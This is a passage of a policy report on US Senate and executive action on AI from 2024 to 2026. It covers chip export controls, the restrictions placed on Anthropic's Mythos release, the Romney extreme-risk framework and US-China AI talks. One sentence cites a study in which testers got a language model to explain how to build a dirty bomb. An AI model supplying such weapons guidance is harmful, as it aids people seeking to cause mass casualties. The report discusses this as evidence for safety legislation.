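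The Commerce Department had published no test of the kind the working group proposed, and had no agreed threshold that Anthropic could have checked before release. The nearest precedent was the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and, as Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* noted, promised a replacement.

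Even the old rule would have fit the case poorly, because Anthropic had not sent its weights abroad. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, pointed out that only access to the model's capabilities crossed the border. Export law's concept of a "deemed export" might cover this. It treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but it is disputable whether querying a hosted model counts as receiving its technology.

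There is a reasonable case for such a power, since a government that learns of a serious danger after release may need to act within hours. Anthropic itself believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Conner accepted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate, but he objected to the secrecy and the opportunity for favouritism. He wanted Congress to require public disclosure and court review, and possibly to give itself the right to overrule the president. Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, likewise objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies.

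The letter has made the framework less voluntary. Kessler said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the June order. On 26 June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad. American controls cannot recall a Chinese model that anyone can download, and the August framework excludes open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

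The Foreign Relations Committee has a direct interest in Conner's question about foreign governments. The British AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. A licence requirement for every foreign national would, on its face, apply to those British testers, so a unilateral order from the Commerce Department could obstruct the joint work it agreed to in its 2024 memorandum with Britain.

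### The subcommittee hearing of December 2025

On 2 December 2025, six months before the Anthropic order, the Foreign Relations Committee's East Asia subcommittee held a hearing on AI competition with China, led by Coons and the chairman, Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) lists four witnesses: Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the historian Chris Miller, the consultant James Mulvenon, and Tarun Chhabra, who ran national security policy at Anthropic.

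In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen argued that computing power was almost certainly America's largest single advantage. Five American companies were expected to spend more than $450 billion on AI in 2026, compared with $326 billion in today's money for the whole Apollo programme. The largest cluster of AI chips already held more than 200,000, and leading chips sold for $25,000 to $60,000 each. Without export controls, he thought, the first cluster of a million chips might well have been built in China.

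His best evidence came from Chinese executives. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the AI company DeepSeek, had said in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were the problem and that money never had been. Liang also estimated that the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power to get the same result.

Allen considered controls on chipmaking equipment even more important. In 2019 Huawei launched an AI chip made with a more advanced process than Nvidia was then using for its own AI chips. Huawei depended on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and American restrictions cut off its access the following year. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, could not buy the most advanced lithography machines and had been stuck at roughly that 2019 level for years.

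Critics reply that sales to China pay for American research, and that a ban gives Chinese companies a reason to develop substitutes and a protected market in which to sell them. Allen conceded part of this. After the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018, Chinese leaders pushed much harder for self-reliance. In 2019, before any significant control applied to it, the memory chip maker YMTC began replacing its American suppliers, an effort that occupied more than 800 people full time.

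But wanting to replace American technology does not mean China can do it, and China also came to dominate solar panels, where the United States had imposed no controls on the equipment. Allen argued that Beijing pursues self-sufficiency whether or not Americans are willing to sell. He did not claim that controls would have prevented China's dominance in solar panels. He compared the argument for selling chips to a proposal to export nuclear submarines, which China would buy and copy while continuing to fund its own shipyards. The comparison does little to help estimate the revenue at stake, because Nvidia's chips sell in far greater numbers than submarines do.

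He had a better answer on lost sales, at least for equipment. Total demand for equipment depends on how many chips the world needs, so machines that China cannot buy go to factories in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States instead. This argument is less reassuring for chip designers, because a Chinese company that cannot get an Nvidia chip may buy one from Huawei, and that sale helps pay for Huawei's next chip.

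### The SAFE Chips Act

Two days after the hearing, Ricketts and Coons introduced a bill to write limits on chip sales into law. Four of its six sponsors sat on Foreign Relations: Ricketts, Coons, Shaheen and Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025), would require a licence to export advanced data centre chips to China or another foreign adversary, and would require the Commerce Department to refuse every application. The ban would depend on the buyer's nationality, so a Chinese company could not avoid it by building a data centre in another country.

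The bill defines a chip as advanced if it meets any one of several thresholds for processing performance and for how fast it moves data to memory and to other chips. The Commerce Department could not change the thresholds for 30 months. After that, it would need a majority vote of an interagency committee and would have to brief Congress first.

The sponsors presented the bill as writing the Trump administration's existing limits into law, according to the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (2025). Four days after the bill was introduced, Trump loosened those limits, announcing that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip well above the bill's thresholds, to approved customers in China. The bill would forbid those sales. It would also prevent the government from trading access to chips for concessions from Beijing, which is a real loss for diplomacy even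 if such a trade might be unwise.

The Senate sent the bill to the Banking Committee, where Ricketts and McCormick also have seats. Commerce would brief Banking and House Foreign Affairs but not Senate Foreign Relations, whose members wrote most of the bill. As of June 2026, Congress Docket's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025) showed no action since the referral.

### The MATCH Act and the defence bill

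The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, is closer to the committee's usual work because it depends on other governments. Ricketts introduced it on 2 April 2026 with Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on a Banking subcommittee. *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Andy Kim, 2026) lists Schumer, a roadmap author, and Risch, the Foreign Relations chairman, as co-sponsors.

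The bill aims to stop adversaries from buying "chokepoint" equipment, meaning machines they cannot build themselves, from the United States or its partners. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026) argued that China uses front companies to evade current controls, which target named companies, and that American restrictions are tighter than those of close allies. American firms therefore lose sales to foreign competitors while China still gets the machines. The bill would press allies to match American controls and would close loopholes for servicing equipment already in China.

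Controls on chipmaking equipment are the most likely to cause friction with allies. The leading foreign equipment makers are Dutch and Japanese, and their countries would bear the lost sales and any Chinese retaliation for a U.S. policy. The Trump administration used a similar argument against the AI Diffusion Rule, which it said would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class access to chips. But controls that only the United States applies would leave a large gap, so the sponsors have to weigh weaker controls against a dispute with allies.

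The MATCH Act's best chance of passing this year has been the annual defence bill. In mid-July senators planned to add it through an amendment that also included the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news item on the Indiana Republican's website. The Chip Security Act would make companies track their AI chips abroad, which goes well beyond the feasibility study in the roadmap. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say in chip sales to countries such as China and ban sales of the most advanced chips for 18 months. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three bills, but much of the technology industry opposed them.

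The day before that report, Senate Democrats had voted against starting debate on the defence bill because of its cost and the war with Iran. By 15 October the House had passed its version, but the Senate's had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The previous year's defence bill had left out another chip measure, Banks's GAIN AI Act. Any of these bills not enacted before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

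### Protecting models from theft

Export controls and licences are of little use if a spy copies a model's weights from the developer's servers. Young has worked on this problem with Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. Their Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would have the National Security Agency, which protects the government's most sensitive networks, write a guide to defending advanced AI systems against theft.

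Like the roadmap's classification proposal, the bill is meant to keep adversaries from acquiring a dangerous system, but it would leave companies free to sell their models and employ foreign engineers. Companies would not have to follow the guide, though, and good security is expensive. The government could make the advice binding through contracts, or Congress could do so in a later law. Young now sits on the Intelligence Committee, which oversees the agency, so he is better placed to pursue this proposal than he was on Foreign Relations.

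## Extreme risks and whether to negotiate with China

Export controls and better security may keep American AI away from China, but they don't address dangerous models that Chinese companies build themselves or American models that cause harm at home. The roadmap covers these dangers briefly and mostly asks committees to study them. Other senators wanted to go further. In 2024, some proposed federal oversight of the most powerful models, and by 2026 some wanted an agreement with Beijing.

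### What the roadmap asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group noted the lack of wide agreement on how to define it or how to tell when a system has reached it. The group asked committees to define the term with experts' help, estimate how likely AGI is and how dangerous it would be, and then write a policy framework based on the answers. Waiting for an agreed definition could delay that framework for a long time. The group also encouraged legislation to help the intelligence agencies continue monitoring adversaries' progress towards AGI.

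The working group had heard proposals to regulate models by size, measured in computing power or number of parameters, and by use. It leaned towards rules based on what a model can do. A size limit is easy to apply, because a developer knows before training roughly how much computing power a model will need, but it doesn't cover a small model that is good at designing toxins. Rules for particular uses, such as hiring or medicine, don't cover a general model used for another purpose. Rules based on capability address the danger directly but depend on tests that can detect it. The working group accepted that committees might need indirect measures until the tests improved.

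The roadmap also asked committees to work out when the government should require tests before release. Meanwhile, it encouraged companies to test their systems and hold back any that did not meet industry standards, which left the industry to decide what was safe enough.

The working group warned that AI could increase the risk from bioweapons. It asked committees to consider the advice of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, including on how to stop adversaries from obtaining what they would need for an AI-assisted bioweapons programme. Young was a member of that commission, so he was partly recommending his own work. He was its chairman by April 2025, when it urged Congress to spend at least $15 billion on biotechnology over five years to stay ahead of China. The roadmap's defence spending priorities also include assessing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear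 (CBRN) threats that AI makes worse, and safeguards against dangerous synthetic pathogens.

None of these items involves talks with China. The roadmap calls for AI agreements only with "allies and international partners", and it mentions the Chinese Communist Party only as a competitor in self-driving cars and energy, or as an example of surveillance to avoid.

On 14 May 2024, the day before the roadmap appeared, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on AI, which Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to in November 2023. Tarun Chhabra, who later testified for Anthropic at the Foreign Relations subcommittee's hearing, led the American side with Seth Center of the State Department. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. But in November 2024 Biden and Xi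 agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can easily check that the other is keeping this promise, though both give up little by keeping it.

### Romney's alternative

Four weeks before the roadmap appeared, Mitt Romney of Utah, a Republican member of Foreign Relations, sent the working group a more specific proposal with Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, who were not on the committee. Their letter, published in *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Office of Senator Angus King, 2024), covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Developers of the largest and most advanced models would have to guard against all four. A federal agency or coordinating body would oversee the models' hardware, development and release, and would update the requirements as the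 technology changed.

The senators drew on warnings from several government departments and on testimony by Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, who feared that a small group working in secret could use AI to develop a new weapon. They also cited a study in which testers got a language model to explain how to build a dirty bomb. They conceded that a dedicated person, especially an expert, could already find much of this information online, but they worried that a model could gather it in one place for someone with no training. In 2024 this was still largely a prediction, so they limited the proposal to models that did not yet exist.

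*Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Jack Reed's office, invited public comments until 17 May. The working group published its roadmap two days before that deadline.

In December 2024, the four senators and Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire turned the framework into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act.

| | Roadmap | Romney framework | December 2024 bill |
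|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme risks covered | AGI and CBRN threats, among many other subjects | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats | The same four, plus radiological threats |
| Developers' duties | None, though it encourages testing | Safeguards on the most advanced models | Safety tests and cybersecurity standards, with penalties |
| Who would oversee them | Left to committees | An agency or coordinating body | A new office in the Commerce Department |
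| Other countries | Agreements with allies, not tied to extreme risks | A "basis for international coordination" | No provision in the sponsors' summary |

The framework's phrase about international coordination is its closest link to the Foreign Relations Committee's work. The letter did not specify which countries should take part, but the senators probably had allies in mind, because it cited a British government report as evidence of allied concern and referred to hostile governments as possible attackers. Their reasoning was sensible, since diplomats can ask other governments to match an American standard only if one exists.

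According to the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the bill's new office would have written a "take-home test" for developers to run on their own models. Its Senate-confirmed head would then have had 90 days to review a model's safeguards, with a presumption of approval. Owners of the most advanced data centres would have had to report the centres' locations, and cloud companies would have had to check the identity of foreign customers. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when that Congress ended and Romney retired. Its 90-day review period was three times the longest one in the Trump administration's voluntary framework of 2026.

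### Criticism of the roadmap

After the roadmap appeared, Romney complained that the United States had still taken no regulatory action against the gravest dangers. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*, which quoted him, found that the roadmap had largely avoided the threat to humanity. It counted one mention of existential risk in the roadmap and related material, a note that some participants in one session were worried about severe harm. That count is slightly unfair, because the roadmap's introduction also refers to "potential doomsday scenarios" and its AGI item calls for committees to assess the danger, though neither passage calls for restrictions on models.

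Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security, argued in a report from about the same time that governments should not wait for concrete harm before regulating frontier models. He wrote that AI advances faster than lawmakers can act and that new models spread quickly around the world. IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, took the opposite view at one of Schumer's sessions, saying that AI did not threaten humanity's existence and that the country did not need a licensing system. IBM instead wanted courts to hold developers and users liable for harm. Liability is a reasonable answer to ordinary harms, but a company could not pay for the damage from a pandemic.

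The working group responded that committees should write the laws. Its four senators could not legislate for the whole Senate, but they had endorsed an exact figure for research spending and could have been as specific about safety tests. Committees were also slow. Romney thought his own proposal was unlikely to pass that year because Congress moves "as slow as molasses".

### Would restraint help China?

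Marco Rubio, then on Foreign Relations, objected in 2023 to licensing AI because American rules would not bind developers in other countries. A fuller argument against restraint, whether by domestic law or by treaty, runs as follows:

1. Licences, reviews or a pause would slow American developers.
2. Chinese developers would slow down less, because no rule applied to them or because Beijing broke its promise.
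3. The American lead is small enough for China to overtake the United States in the time lost.
4. Chinese leadership in AI would be more dangerous than American leadership with fewer safeguards.

How much a rule slows developers depends on its design. The 90-day review in Romney's bill would have delayed a model's release, but the developer could have kept training the next one, whereas a pause would stop the research. Unclear rules also hurt developers. In August 2026 a group of senators wrote to Rubio and other officials that opaque limits on American models made Chinese ones more attractive to customers (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). They asked for a clear public framework, so they were objecting to secrecy and not to rules as such.

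China also reportedly requires testing and registration for some AI applications, although it is unclear how consistently it enforces this. Its record gives Americans reason for distrust. Young and Ted Budd of North Carolina asked the Commerce Department to investigate American officials' allegations that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence services, according to *Young, Budd Urge Commerce Department to Probe DeepSeek AI’s Connections to China* (Office of Senator Todd Young). If true, the allegations show that a leading Chinese developer works with the state, but they do not show that China breaks agreements on AI, because it has made very few.

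The size of the American lead depends on what one measures. Coons and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, stressed the gap in chip production in a resolution supporting limits on chip sales, which Roll Call covered in *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025). A wide gap in chips suggests that the United States has time for a few months of testing. The gap in finished models may be narrower, as Anthropic's finding about Kimi K2.7 suggests, though one shared ability is weak evidence about the overall gap. If the lead is only a few months, a long pause by the United States alone could lose it, but a short review before release probably would not.

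The claim that Chinese leadership in AI would be worse is most persuasive for military power and surveillance. It is much less persuasive for accidents and pandemics, since a pathogen designed with an American model would be just as deadly as one designed with a Chinese model.

### The case for a deal

Supporters of negotiation argue that the United States and China share those dangers. People can misuse a model far from where it was trained, and the harm can spread across borders. Neither country can remove the danger alone because both build very capable systems, so each would gain if the other avoided a disaster.

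That reasoning shows that both countries could be better off if both kept an agreement. But each might do better still by secretly carrying on while the other stopped, so an agreement on the most serious limits would need verification. The senators who wrote to Trump in September 2026 pointed to American and Soviet arms control, in which two hostile governments accepted ways to check compliance. Missiles are easier to check than AI training, though. A satellite can photograph a missile silo or a large data centre, but it cannot show whether the data centre is training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers. Chips that report how their owners use them might help, if both governments trusted the chips.

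The American lead makes a mutual pause harder to negotiate. If both sides kept to it, the United States would stay ahead, so China would have a reason to refuse or to use the pause to catch up on chips. If China cheated, the United States would lose more than it would without a lead. At the 2023 hearing, Risch expressed distrust of governments that break international rules. That is a strong objection to a pause but a weak one to a hotline, which needs almost no verification.

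### Talks with China in 2026

Before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, sixteen senators from both parties backed a resolution by Coons and Ricketts urging a tough stance on China. Half of the sixteen sat on Foreign Relations, and the cosponsors included Young (Office of Senator Coons, 2026). The Washington Examiner reported in *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) that the two presidents agreed at the summit to start talks on AI between their governments. The ten Democrats on Foreign Relations responded that dialogue with China was important but that Trump had failed to use the summit to advance American aims.

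On 18 September, six days before Xi was due in Washington, Gregory Meeks and 28 other House Democrats wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and to Rubio, who was by then Secretary of State. They asked for shared safety standards and red lines, a permanent crisis channel, measures to stop advanced AI from spreading to third parties, and contact between American and Chinese researchers. In an excerpt from the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026), they argued that the two countries had no reliable way to tell each other about AI risks.

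Seventeen Democratic senators wrote to Trump on 23 September asking for a formal agreement with China on how companies develop, test and use frontier models, with human control over autonomous systems. Chris Van Hollen led the letter, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, publicised it. The senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes their request for "technological verification" of any terms. They did not want the talks to delay safeguards at home.

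IANS names five of the 17 signatories, two of whom, Van Hollen and Tammy Duckworth of Illinois, sit on Foreign Relations. Other Democrats on the committee may have signed, but no Republican did. Duckworth had also cosponsored the Coons–Ricketts resolution, so she evidently saw no conflict between a tough China policy and a safety agreement. Elizabeth Warren, another signatory, joined Schumer that day at a news conference on the summit, as Democrats pressed Trump on chip controls (Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026)).

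Republican support for talks was easier to find in the House. On 24 September the bipartisan Problem Solvers Caucus (2026) released a letter from its AI working group that called for coordination with China on testing and incident reporting. The letter also called for clear consequences for AI-enabled cyberattacks on American infrastructure.

Trump had already rejected limits on AI development in a speech at the United Nations, according to Enikos' *Politico* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report. However, he agreed with Xi to regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that there were no major breakthroughs but that some experts considered the steps important. The table compares the announcements with what members of Congress had requested.

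| Request | What each side would need to verify | Outcome of the September summit |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | Nothing | Agreed, with the next exchange due in November |
| Channel for incidents or crises | Very little | Agreed |
| Shared testing standards | Test results, and perhaps access to models | Not announced |
| Mutual pause in development | Large training runs, including secret ones | Not announced |

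The letters probably did not cause the agreement. American and Chinese teams had already held AI talks during trade consultations a few days before the summit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

The two governments use different names for the subject. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council referred to AI in both cases. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. To most researchers, however, superintelligence means a system far more capable than people, so officials could disagree about whether a failure of an ordinary model is worth reporting. Clear definitions, as requested in the roadmap, would help here.

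The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent announced on 11 November that the new dialogue had begun. His role is awkward for Foreign Relations because the Finance Committee oversees his department, the Treasury. The two governments could start the talks without a Senate vote, but the formal agreement the 17 senators wanted might require one if the president submitted it as a treaty.

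### Young's letter to Rubio

Young took a different approach from the 17 Democrats. On 24 September, the day of Xi's visit, he asked Rubio to have the National Security Council hold formal discussions with AI developers and cybersecurity experts. Gold (2026) reported in *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* that Young warned of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and electricity grids. In his news release, carried by Targeted News Service, Young specified that the discussions should be recurring.

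Young addressed Rubio as national security adviser, a White House post that Rubio holds while also serving as Secretary of State. The Senate does not confirm the national security adviser, and advisers rarely testify before its committees. Young was therefore asking Rubio for help in the role that the Foreign Relations Committee can least easily supervise.

The idea resembles the AI Insight Forums, with security officials in place of senators. It is also close to the roadmap's suggestion that committees explore a centre where AI companies and the government could share information about risks. The idea avoids Rubio's objection to licensing because it would not restrict developers. But companies would not have to disclose their test results, and American developers could tell officials only a limited amount about what their Chinese competitors were building.
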